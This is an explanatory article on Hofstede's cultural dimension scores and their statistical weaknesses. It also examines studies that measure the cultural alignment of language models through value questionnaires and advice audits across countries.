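The constant only shifts every country's score by the same amount, so that the scores fall roughly between 0 and 100. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave the questionnaire to language models and added 15 to power distance and 82.5 to uncertainty avoidance for this reason. Some of Hofstede's own scores still fall outside the range. *Dimension data matrix*, the download page on his website, lists Greece at 112 for uncertainty avoidance and also offers a trimmed version for people who need a maximum of 100.

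Hofstede and Minkov recommend 50 similar respondents from each country and advise against using fewer than 20. Even 50 respondents give only a rough score. If answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1 and the four answers are unrelated, the standard error of a power distance score is √(2 × 35² + 2 × 25²) ÷ √*n*, which is 8.6 points for 50 people. The 95% interval for the gap between two countries is then about ±24 points with 50 respondents per country and ±38 points with 20. The 54.5-point gap between A and B would be clear with either sample size, but a 20-point gap could be due to chance.

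The respondents also have to be *matched*, meaning that apart from nationality they are similar in everything that might affect their answers, including age, gender, education, occupation and the date of the survey. A new sample can't match the date of the IBM surveys, which were done around 1970, so Hofstede and Minkov rule out comparing new scores directly with published ones. If a company surveys its users in Lagos and calculates a power distance of 60, it can't learn anything about the difference between them and Americans by comparing that score with the published American score of 40.

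Researchers make this mistake in print too. Fischer and Al-Issa gave an Arabic version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at one university in the United Arab Emirates. They called their 2012 article "In for a surprise" because the scores differed from those of IBM's Arab employees four decades earlier. Hofstede replied in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013) that the surprise would have been justified only if the scores had been similar. He did accept the comparison among the seven groups of students, since they were more or less matched. He argued that new studies usually reproduce the differences between countries, even though they can't be expected to reproduce the scores.

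To connect new scores with old ones, a researcher has to include at least one country from the IBM set and shift all the new scores by the difference between that country's published score and its new one. Suppose a new survey gives country A a score of 71 and country B a score of 16.5, and B's published score is 35. The researcher adds 18.5 to both new scores, which raises A's to 89.5. This *anchoring* assumes that B has not changed since the original survey, which is one reason to use several such countries and average the differences.

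### Objections to the scores

In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticized the framework. As Eringa, Caudron and colleagues recount in *How relevant are Hofstede's dimensions for inter-cultural studies*, he objected that employees of one company can't represent a whole nation, that five dimensions are too few and that the IBM data were out of date. Hofstede answered that he had measured differences between nations, not absolute values. On this view, it doesn't matter that IBM's employees were unusual, as long as they were unusual in the same way in every country.

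The gaps between countries' scores are right only if IBM employees differed from their compatriots by the same amount everywhere, which is a large assumption. If they were 10 points more individualist in every country, every score would be 10 points too high and the gaps would be right. But if they were 10 points more individualist in the United States and 30 points more in a country where only a small, foreign-educated elite could get such a job, the gap between the two countries would come out 20 points too small. The IBM data can't rule this out, because they include nobody who worked elsewhere. *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research* lists later studies that supported the results among airline pilots, civil service managers, "up-market" consumers and elites. Many of these people also had unusually good jobs or high incomes, so their answers could have the same distortion.

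Some of the original samples were also tiny. IBM's surveys reached 79 people in seven Arab countries in 1967–1969 and another 62 in 1971–1973. Hofstede left these countries out of his 1980 book for that reason, then combined them into a single "Arab-speaking region" in later editions. The original score for Egypt or Saudi Arabia is therefore an average across seven countries, based on at most 141 people.

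Hofstede addressed the age of the data by arguing that national values change slowly, because children learn them before the age of ten from parents who did the same. The rankings could also stay the same if values changed at a similar rate everywhere. Gerlach and Eriksson report that Taras, Steel and Kirkman tested this in a 2012 meta-analysis of replications. The later studies agreed fairly closely with Hofstede's country differences, but the agreement weakened over time. Repeated measurements with early versions of the VSM had correlations of 0.61 to 0.75.

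If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.7 means that about a quarter of all pairs of countries would swap places between two surveys, though pairs that were far apart in the first would seldom do so. The true agreement may also be lower, since researchers whose scores were very different from Hofstede's may have found it harder to publish.

The evidence on the current questionnaire is worse. Gerlach and Eriksson asked 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries 12 of its questions, enough to score three dimensions. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the questions in a scale rise and fall together. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, and Hofstede had reported 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism in the IBM data.

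| Dimension | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With four questions, an alpha of 0.70 requires an average correlation between questions of about 0.37. The four individualism questions had an alpha of 0.04, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.01. The negative alphas mean that countries that scored high on one power distance question tended, if anything, to score low on the others.

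A 2001 study of 23 countries by Spector, Cooper and Sparks had already found poor and sometimes negative alphas for an earlier version. Hofstede replied in 2002 that the scale must be reliable because the country scores predicted other things well, and that poorly matched samples might explain the poor alphas. Neither reply works well for the 2013 version. The new scores barely agree with the published ones, and restricting the sample to young female students did not raise the alphas to an acceptable level. The samples were not obviously odd either, because their answers about another value, autonomy, correlated at 0.65 with those of nationally representative samples. Young students may have little experience of bosses, which could partly explain the result for power distance but hardly the one for indulgence.

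Changes to the questions may explain some of the poor results. Only one of the four power distance questions, about having two bosses, resembles an original IBM question, and it agreed best with the published scores (0.54). The question about moderation had a correlation of 0.02 with published indulgence scores, although restraint is supposed to be the opposite end of that dimension. Gerlach and Eriksson advise researchers to use other instruments. Their result is weaker evidence against the older published scores, which come from different questions, but it means that researchers can't confidently update those scores with the VSM.

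Minkov, who co-wrote the 2013 manual, later became a critic of the framework. In a 2021 study, he and Anneli Kaasa failed to reproduce the masculinity and uncertainty avoidance dimensions across 47 countries. The Culture Factor, formerly Hofstede Insights, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that he also guided the research behind its latest scores. Its October 2023 update cut the American score for individualism from 91 to 60. The older scores are still available on Hofstede's website, so two studies citing "Hofstede's individualism" may be using quite different numbers. Comparing their results requires knowing which version each study used.

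Even a perfect national average would hide most of the variation between people. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman analysed 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. Suppose two countries are two standard deviations apart in the country ranking, which is a wide gap. If values are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the higher-scoring country would still score below a random person from the other country about a quarter of the time.

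### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of reading country scores as if they described individuals. A relationship between country averages may be absent or reversed among the people in each country. In the invented figures below, three people in each country report how much they defer to authority, from 0 to 10, and how many of an AI assistant's last ten suggestions they followed.

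| Country | Deference of the three people | Suggestions each followed | Average deference | Average followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 8 | 8, 4, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 9 | 9, 5, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 6, 10 | 10, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 |

Across the three country averages, the correlation between deference and following the AI is +1. Within each country it is −1, and across all nine people it is −0.88. This could happen if deferential employees prefer to ask their boss, while employers in more deferential countries are more likely to order everyone to use the AI. A company that saw only the averages might add warnings against over-reliance for its most deferential users, who are the least likely to follow the assistant's suggestions.

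Hofstede and Minkov warn against the same error. Their manual forbids scoring an individual because the questions in each VSM scale are supposed to vary together across countries but need not do so across people. The mistake is common enough that a 2018 post on Hofstede's website, *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian*, included a plea to "please, please spread the message" that the VSM is not an individual-level questionnaire. Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik recommend that management researchers and trainers avoid the scores altogether, according to the encyclopedia article *Geert Hofstede*. That seems too strict for a study that compares only countries. A study of individual users could use the CVSCALE of Yoo, Donthu and Lenartowicz, which covers Hofstede's first five dimensions.

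### Other ways to compare cultures

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz measured people's basic values in life as a whole, whereas Hofstede's IBM questions were mostly about work. Schwartz's 1994 study covered school teachers and university students in 38 nations, and Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) later published data from managers who had answered his survey. For a study of advice about family or friendship, Schwartz's values are probably more relevant than questions about bosses.

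GLOBE, an international project on leadership, surveyed middle managers in food processing, finance and telecommunications companies in 62 societies. It asked them to describe their society both as it is and as it should be. Descriptions of society as it is may capture shared expectations, such as tact at work, that questions about personal values miss. GLOBE's scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance are not interchangeable with Hofstede's. Brewer and Venaik found severe problems when they compared equivalent dimensions from the two frameworks.

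The World Values Survey uses nationally representative samples, so it doesn't rely on one company or profession to represent a country. Its sixth wave, from 2010 to 2014, covered more than 85,000 people in 60 countries and societies. The survey asks about religion, politics, family and much else, and researchers have to decide which questions to combine into a score.

The *cultural distance index* avoids that choice by using a large number of World Values Survey questions. Muthukrishna, Bell, Henrich and colleagues introduced it in 2020, adapting a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations. For each question, it measures the share of variation in answers that lies between two countries. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 40% in another answer yes to a question. The chance that two randomly chosen people from the same country give different answers is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32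 in the first country and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 in the second, an average of 0.40. In an equal mix of the two populations, 60% would answer yes and the chance would be 0.48. The distance on this question is therefore (0.48 − 0.40) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.17. It would be 0 if the same percentage answered yes in both countries, and 1 if everyone in one country answered yes and everyone in the other answered no.

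The index compares whole distributions, so it accounts for disagreement within each country. But it does not show the direction of a difference, so two countries can be equally distant from the United States because one is more religious and the other is less so. The index would not help a company predict which of them will prefer a single clear recommendation.

### Choosing countries and forming hypotheses

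A Hofstede score is most useful before a study begins. A team that can repeat the American experiment in only one other country could pick one that differs sharply on the dimension being studied. For example, the older published scores for uncertainty avoidance are 46 for the United States and 92 for Japan, and ordinary measurement error is unlikely to reverse a gap that wide. The team could then predict that Japanese users will prefer a clear recommendation more strongly than Americans do. It should check that another framework or a recent survey also finds a contrast, and measure the relevant value in its own participants, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

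The dimensions can also be useful as a list of things that people reasonably disagree about. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday decisions with two possible actions, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension. Their experiment required the two ends to conflict, but it did not depend on the accuracy of any country's score.

None of these scores can predict what a particular user wants. A designer who makes an assistant soften its criticism for every user in Osaka will misjudge many of them, including some who are blunter than the average user in Ohio. Asking users how direct they want feedback to be takes one question and gives better evidence than their country's score.

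## Giving value questionnaires to a language model

Hofstede designed his questionnaire for people, but researchers now also give it to language models to see which country's people a model's answers most resemble. They call the closeness of the match *cultural alignment*. Much of the evidence that AI assistants lean toward American values comes from these tests, which measure only the model's answers, not how users respond to it.

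### From questions to a distance

A researcher first picks a questionnaire, usually the VSM or questions from the World Values Survey, and a language to ask in. The researcher then decides whether to name a country. Telling a model which country or culture to answer for is called *cultural prompting*. A typical instruction is "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." If the instruction names no country, the answers are supposed to reveal the model's default values.

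Assistants often refuse to say how they feel, so the researcher may have to reword the questions. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". This gets an answer, but the new question is about people in general rather than the respondent. A Japanese employee could say that the average person is often nervous without being nervous herself.

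The researcher then asks the same questions many times and treats each completed questionnaire as one respondent. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and Luther and Brown set it high to imitate the variety among people. The researcher puts the average answers into the VSM formulas, which give six scores, and then measures how far these are from a country's published scores. Luther and Brown add up the absolute differences on the six dimensions. The table shows the calculation for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, asked in English with no country named.

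| Dimension | Model | United States | Gap | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 43 | 40 | 3 | 80 | 37 |
| Individualism | 104.25 | 91 | 13.25 | 20 | 84.25 |
| Masculinity | 32.5 | 62 | 29.5 | 66 | 33.5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 43.75 | 46 | 2.25 | 30 | 13.75 |
| Long-term orientation | 52.75 | 26 | 26.75 | 87 | 34.25 |
| Indulgence | 66.5 | 68 | 1.5 | 24 | 42.5 |
| Total distance | | | 76.25 | | 245.25 |

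Luther and Brown count a total of up to 90 as strong alignment and a total between 90 and 120 as soft alignment. By that standard, the model aligns strongly with the United States and does not align with China.

### Early results

The first studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so their results are mostly of historical interest. *Probing Pre-trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2023) turned survey questions into sentences with a gap and gave them to models that fill in missing words. The answers differed between languages but matched the human surveys only weakly. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) put Hofstede's questions to ChatGPT. Its answers matched American scores well when the prompt set an American context, but it adapted less well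 to other countries. Asking in English also reduced the differences between countries and shifted the answers towards American ones.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to the World Values Survey with those of people in dozens of countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people answered like the model, with a correlation of −0.70. Masoud, Liu and colleagues built Hofstede's Cultural Alignment Test from the Values Survey Module (VSM) and used it to test how well Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the values of the United States, China and Arab countries. All three models did poorly. GPT-4 adapted best, particularly to China, but the results changed with the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings.

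### Two studies from December 2025

For *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown tested six models in English and in Chinese, with prompts that named the United States, China or no country. They collected 20 completed questionnaires for each combination, or 17,280 answers in all. When asked in English with no country named, four of the six models, including both DeepSeek models, aligned strongly with the United States. The older GPT-4 was closer to China, at a distance of 128, than to the United States, at 192.

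The study's main practical question was whether language or cultural prompting could bring the models closer to China.

| Distance to China | English | Chinese | English, told to be Chinese | Chinese, told to be Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 298.5 | 233.5 | 176.75 | 243.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245.25 | 195.75 | 170.5 | 221.5 |
| GPT-4 | 127.75 | 227.75 | 161 | 230 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 89.25 | 160.5 | 93.25 |
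| GPT-4o | 215.5 | 186 | 114.75 | 122.25 |
| GPT-5 | 222.75 | 213 | 164.25 | 148.75 |
| All six | 1,349.75 | 1,145.25 | 947.75 | 1,059 |

Switching from English to Chinese reduced the models' total distance from China by 15.2%, but GPT-4.1 alone accounted for nearly three quarters of that reduction, and GPT-4 moved 100 points further away. Naming China in an English prompt reduced the total distance more, by 29.8%, and only GPT-4 moved away. Adding the same instruction to a Chinese prompt moved four of the six models further from China. Neither DeepSeek model was closer to China than to the United States under any condition.

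Other work also suggests that language is an unreliable way to bring a model's answers closer to local opinion. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better where they were better at the language, but models from OpenAI and the research institute AI2 showed no consistent pattern.

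In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown tested eight models in English only, with 50 questionnaires for each of seven conditions: no country named, China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. With no country named, five models were closest to the United States, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any country. Naming a country reduced the overall distance for seven of the eight models, including by 23.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but increased it by 38% for Llama 3.1. The effect also varied by country.

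| Country | Total distance, no country named | Total distance, country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,276 | 991 | −22% |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 | −19% |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 | −17% |
| United States | 1,028 | 892 | −13% |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 | +4% |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 | +14% |

When told to be French, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown take this as a sign of American dominance within the West. But part of the reason is that every model's simulated French respondents scored below the published French power distance score of 68, with DeepSeek-V3's scoring as low as −1.6. Only a survey of French people could show whether the models are wrong about the French or whether the published score, which began with IBM employees around 1970, is a poor guide to how French people would answer the 2013 questions.

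### Debate statements instead of survey questions

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a model's leanings follow the nationality of its developer, contrary to both December studies. The researchers collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They had two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) decide which Hofstede dimensions each statement concerned and which end of the dimension agreement would indicate. The models then gave their own opinions on the statements. The American models generally supported banning unpaid internships and the Chinese models did not, which the researchers interpreted as a difference in power distance.

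On all six dimensions, the two pairs differed in the same direction as people in the two countries. However, this comparison included only the statements on which the pairs had disagreed, which exaggerates any difference between them. When all the relevant statements are averaged, with each model answering in its developer's language, each model is closer to one from the other country than to the other member of its pair. The gaps on the six dimensions (each scored from −2 to +2) add up to 0.70 between DeepSeek and Llama, compared with 2.39 between DeepSeek and Qwen. They add up to 1.51 between GPT and Qwen, compared with 2.88 between GPT and Llama.

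The labels are another weak point, because the models being tested wrote them. Four people with American and European backgrounds checked a sample and mostly accepted the models' choices of dimension. Someone might also oppose a ban on unpaid internships because of their views on labour markets, which may have little to do with deference to the powerful. The study is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek and Qwen share a "Chinese" outlook, and its results match the December studies' finding that DeepSeek doesn't fit China's published profile.

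### Changing the format of the questions

If a model has something like values, its answers shouldn't change much when the answer options are rearranged. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with 180 international opinion questions and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Format affects human answers too, but everyone in a survey usually gets the same format. For a model, the choice of format could determine which country it seems to resemble.

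Khan and colleagues also tried an indirect test. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and asked models which applicant they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating strongly changed the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, with an effect of 0.77. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to career coach or job applicant also changed some preferences. The preference on power distance was more stable. It barely changed under any of these variations, and asking for reasons first had an effect of only 0.015.

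Forcing a model to choose can create a preference that disappears when the model is allowed to decline. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of 11 countries when they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added one, the model chose it every time. The neutral answer is not necessarily more truthful, since post-training may have taught the model to give it regardless of its other tendencies. But anyone who reports the ranking as a finding about the model needs to mention that the scale had no neutral option.

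Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, gave five models ten World Values Survey questions and told them to answer as someone from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. When GPT-4o answered in English as a Bangladeshi, 80% of its answers matched the survey exactly. Reversing the scale cut that to 40%, a loss of four matches. DeepSeek-R1's match rate rose from 40% to 60% on the same test, so there is no simple correction for option order.

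Kabir and colleagues argue that models match human cultures better when they can answer in their own words. In two further versions, the models responded to statements in free text, and GPT-4o converted their replies to points on the survey's scale. The evidence depends on how one counts a match. With partial credit for near misses, free text beat both multiple-choice versions in 10 of the 15 English comparisons, but on exact matches it did so in only 3. Free text lets a model decline to take a position, which a numbered scale hides, but it doesn't clearly produce a better match.

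A good match on one dimension is also weak evidence of a match on the others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on one or two Hofstede dimensions and compared those groupings with the one based on all six. The agreement was close to chance for both the models' scores and the human ones. Even if a model is as individualist as the average American, it may not resemble Americans in other respects.

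### Whether repeated answers make a population

Giving the same questionnaire to one model many times gives a better estimate of what that model tends to output under that prompt, but it adds no new respondents. Twenty answers from the model differ only because of the randomness in how it picks words, while answers from twenty Americans come from people with different jobs, families and histories.

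The December results show how little the answers can vary. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 for uncertainty avoidance in all six conditions. If people's answers to each question had a standard deviation of 1 and were unrelated, the standard error for a sample of 20 would be about 15 points, so six groups of people would almost never get identical scores, even if they came from the same population. In the larger study, 14 of the 56 combinations of model and condition had an uncertainty avoidance score of exactly 61.65, including DeepSeek-V3 answering as a Chinese person, Llama 3.1 as an Indian and Mistral Large as an Iranian.

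Random variation may also fail to resemble the disagreements within a country. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, examined agreement on World Values Survey questions in 10 countries. The models' answers often either lacked a coherent consensus or agreed far too much. An average can hide both problems. If half a country wants strict obedience at work and half wants none, a model that always answers "sometimes" will match the country's average but not the view of anyone in it.

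A related problem affects a result from Khan and colleagues. They told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries and found that the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. Tuning the prompt on examples of human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. They concluded that people in any other country were a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it. However, a country's average smooths out individual quirks, unlike a model's answer to a single question. One real person from each country might also have been far from these averages.

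### Whether the distance to a country means anything

The main comparison in most of these studies breaks the VSM's rules on matching and anchoring. A model has no age, education or occupation to match. *The American Ghost in the Machine* counts its 56 combinations of model and condition towards the manual's minimum of ten countries, although no people took part.

Without an anchor, the constants in the formulas are arbitrary. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of the models' range at or near 50, so adding one unusual model could change every other model's distance from the United States. Their two studies used different constants. GPT-4.1, asked in English with no country named, was 155 points from the United States in one study and 108 in the other. The constants explain only about 11 points of that 47-point difference. Most of the rest comes from different answers to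 the power distance questions under nominally the same prompt.

Scores near the middle can also look like alignment with a particular country. On the published scores that Luther and Brown used, a respondent who scored 50 on every dimension would be at a distance of 70 from India, 79 from Iran, 98 from France, 109 from the United States, 141 from Japan and 160 from China. This respondent would count as strongly aligned with India and Iran and softly aligned with France and the United States, without having answered like people from any particular country. GPT-4.1 (108) and Claude Opus 4 (114) were about as far from the United States as this respondent, so their "soft alignment" isn't evidence of an American outlook. DeepSeek-V3.1, at 52, was much closer to the United States than a flat profile would be.

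*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for 20 countries were close together and near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension. The paper therefore proposes judging a model partly by how far its answers for a country differ from the global average.

Even DeepSeek-V3.1's result depends on which published scores one uses. Luther and Brown used the older American individualism score of 91. With the newer score of 60, the model's distance would be 83 instead of 52. The scores that Gerlach and Eriksson obtained from real people with the current questionnaire barely agreed with the published ones, so a model that answered exactly like those people would fail the alignment test in many countries.

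### Comparing a model with itself

Hofstede expected new studies to reproduce the differences between countries' scores, not the scores themselves. The nearest equivalent for a model is to change only the country in the prompt, then compare the change in its scores with the published difference. Subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels the constants and any habit that affects both sets of answers equally. Luther and Brown reported distances instead, but their scores for the eight models allow this calculation. The table shows each model's scores when answering as a Japanese person minus its scores when answering as an American.

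| Dimension | Published difference, Japan minus US | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5 | Models with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +14 | +22 | +74 | 6 of 8 |
| Individualism | −45 | −55 | −92 | 6 of 8 |
| Masculinity | +33 | +43 | −46 | 2 of 8 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +46 | +57 | +48 | 8 of 8 |
| Long-term orientation | +62 | +37 | +19 | 7 of 8 |
| Indulgence | −26 | −62 | −102 | 8 of 8 |

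This gives a more favourable picture than the distances do. The models moved in the right direction in 37 of 48 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on every dimension. But GPT-5's answers look like a caricature of Japan, with the difference in power distance about five times too large and the one in indulgence about four times too large. Most of the models also got masculinity wrong, although Japan's published score of 95 is one of its most distinctive.

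The directions might be right only because the model is repeating what people have written about Japan. Hofstede's scores, and many summaries of them, are on the web and probably in the training data. The change in the model's output would still be real if it held up when the scale was reversed and the question reworded. It would show that naming Japan makes the model describe a more cautious and restrained person, but not that the description is accurate or that the model gives different advice to someone who mentions living in Osaka. Testing whether the survey answers carry over to advice requires putting the same issue to a model both as a survey question and as a request for help, as Pourdavood did in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* with 55 World Values Survey questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

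## Testing the advice a model gives to people in different countries

A model's answers to a values questionnaire may not match the advice it gives. A company can train its model to respond neutrally to general questions such as "How important is religion in your life?" Someone in Lagos who asks whether to miss a religious festival for a work presentation is describing their own situation and wants a recommendation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) adds that a model may give a culturally suitable answer to an obvious question about values but then give advice that doesn't match it.

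### Identifying a culture and acting on it

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested models on five of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, using 50 requests for advice for each. Every request required the model to choose between two options, one for each end of the dimension. In one, the user asks whether to take a medicine that would protect their vulnerable family but make the user ill. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one.

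The team gave the requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, for 36 countries. They indicated the country either through cultural prompting with a persona, such as someone "proudly and thoroughly" from Italy, or by translating the request into a language spoken mainly in that country. They left out Spanish and Arabic because each is spoken in many countries.

Kharchenko and colleagues concluded that the models could tell the values apart but did not consistently apply them in advice. They based the first conclusion on the models' answers, which could sort countries into high and low scorers with an accuracy of 58% to 86%. These are the highest accuracies the team obtained, and an accuracy of 72% would mean little if 70% of the countries were in the same group, because always guessing that group would be right 70% of the time.

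The evidence for the second half is stronger. With a persona, the correlation between a country's individualism score and the share of individualist advice was between 0.18 and 0.46, depending on the model. With language alone, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.48. GPT-4's advice correlated moderately with countries' uncertainty avoidance scores when it was given a persona (0.39), but negatively with language alone (−0.35). On long-term orientation, more than 80% of all answers chose the long-term option, which left little room for differences between countries. The paper's significance tests are not much help because they mark a correlation of −0.03 as significant, which is impossible with 36 countries. The tests probably treat thousands of separate answers as independent.

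Some replies were crude stereotypes. Llama 3 used "comrade" in most of its answers when playing a Russian, and Command R+ advised a Russian to give up "weak American social media platforms" and drink vodka with friends. The instruction to be "proudly and thoroughly" Russian may have encouraged this.

The team also reports that the models treated Japan as collectivist, although its newer individualism score is close to the American one. The models were right by the older scores, which were 46 for Japan and 91 for the United States.

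*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models, using a task with correct answers. The researchers put clues to the user's country into a conversation, such as a French shop or phone number, then asked the model about a temperature, distance or price in a picture. For a temperature, the correct answer is in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American.

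When asked directly, the best models identified the country about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. The gap narrowed for most models when the user stated the country, and the larger models nearly closed it when told to work out the user's background before answering. Units are much simpler than family duty, but the result shows that a model can have the relevant information and still not use it.

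### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit is a useful example because it publishes its prompts and most of its numbers. It gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dilemmas include whether to leave a degree course that one's parents chose, accept an arranged marriage, move abroad as the eldest child of ageing parents, and challenge a manager. Each ends with "What should I do?"

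The audit separates the language of a request from the country named in it by using four conditions.

| Condition | Language | Country named | Version for India |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | English | No | The dilemma in English |
| C2 | Local | No | The dilemma in Hindi |
| C3 | Local | Yes | The dilemma in Hindi, with "I am from India" |
| C4 | English | Yes | The dilemma in English, with "I am from India" |

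Comparing C3 with C4 shows the effect of language when the model knows the country. Comparing C2 with C3 shows the effect of naming the country when the language stays the same. C1 is the same text for everyone, so Jeripity Venkata ran it once and used it as the American baseline. The other nine countries each had three conditions, so the three models gave 810 answers, plus 30 for the baseline.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and subtracted an *anchor*, a number from 1 to 5 based on how people in that country had answered a related World Values Survey question. If an answer's average score was 3.9 and the anchor was 2.4, the gap was +1.5, meaning the advice was more individualist than people's survey answers.

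The average gap was +0.76, with gaps of +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata highlights Nigeria (+1.85), India (+0.82) and Japan (−0.43), the only country with a negative gap. The paper describes the gap as largest in Nigeria and India, but its tables imply larger gaps than India's in Russia (+1.19), China (+1.16) and Brazil (+0.89). They also imply a gap of +0.65 for the United States, so by this measure the advice is too individualist for Americans as well.

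The gap was widest for the dilemmas about a woman whose husband wants her to give up her career (+1.85) and about an arranged marriage (+1.78). It was negative for the dilemma about challenging a manager (−0.26), and Jeripity Venkata interprets this result as deference at work.

### Problems with the survey anchors

The gaps depend on the anchors, most of which seem to come from the wrong questions. The audit lists the numbers of the five survey questions it used, but in the World Values Survey questionnaire for that wave, four of those numbers belong to questions on other topics.

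| Dilemmas | The audit's label | The survey question with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' choice of degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Woman's career after marriage | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
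| Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event | Religion | Importance of religion |

Jeripity Venkata may have used the right data but given the wrong numbers. Still, the anchors fit the questions in the last column. Mexico has the highest possible anchor, 5.00, on the "authority" question. In the World Values Survey (2024), 54% of respondents in Mexico had no confidence at all in their government, but this is very weak evidence about whether Mexicans think a student should defy their parents.

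The rescaling is also doubtful. Several anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, and Jeripity Venkata explains that these countries' averages are at the ends of the answer scale. A national average can only reach the end of the scale if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. Japan has an anchor of 5.00 for the two marriage dilemmas. In the World Values Survey (2023) data for Japan, 1,091 people thought that greater respect for authority would be bad, 226 didn't mind and 25 thought it would be good. The average is 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 3, or 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

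The same calculation gives about 4.1 for Mexico's confidence in government instead of 5.00, and the World Values Survey data for the United States give about 3.6 instead of 4.10. These figures are unweighted, but weighting could not produce an average of 5.00 when respondents gave different answers. The audit probably set 1 and 5 at the lowest and highest national averages in some group of countries. In that case, an anchor shows only where a country stands relative to the others in that group.

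Even if the questions and rescaling were correct, the judges' scores and the countries' anchors would not share a zero point. A score of 3 from the judges means that the advice was balanced, whereas an anchor of 3 means that a country's average was halfway between two survey answers or between two other countries. If the judges had been half a point stricter, Gemini's average gap would have disappeared without any change in its advice.

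The audit's main statistical test can't detect this problem, because it measures only whether the average gap differs reliably from zero. It also treats the 840 answers as independent, although they concern ten dilemmas. When Jeripity Venkata corrected for this, the test statistic for Claude fell from 10.8 to between 3.9 and 6.8, but the result was still statistically significant.

A better test is whether advice is more individualist in countries with more individualist anchors. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.42 for the three models. With only ten countries, it would need to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the audit can't show whether the advice follows its measure of national values.

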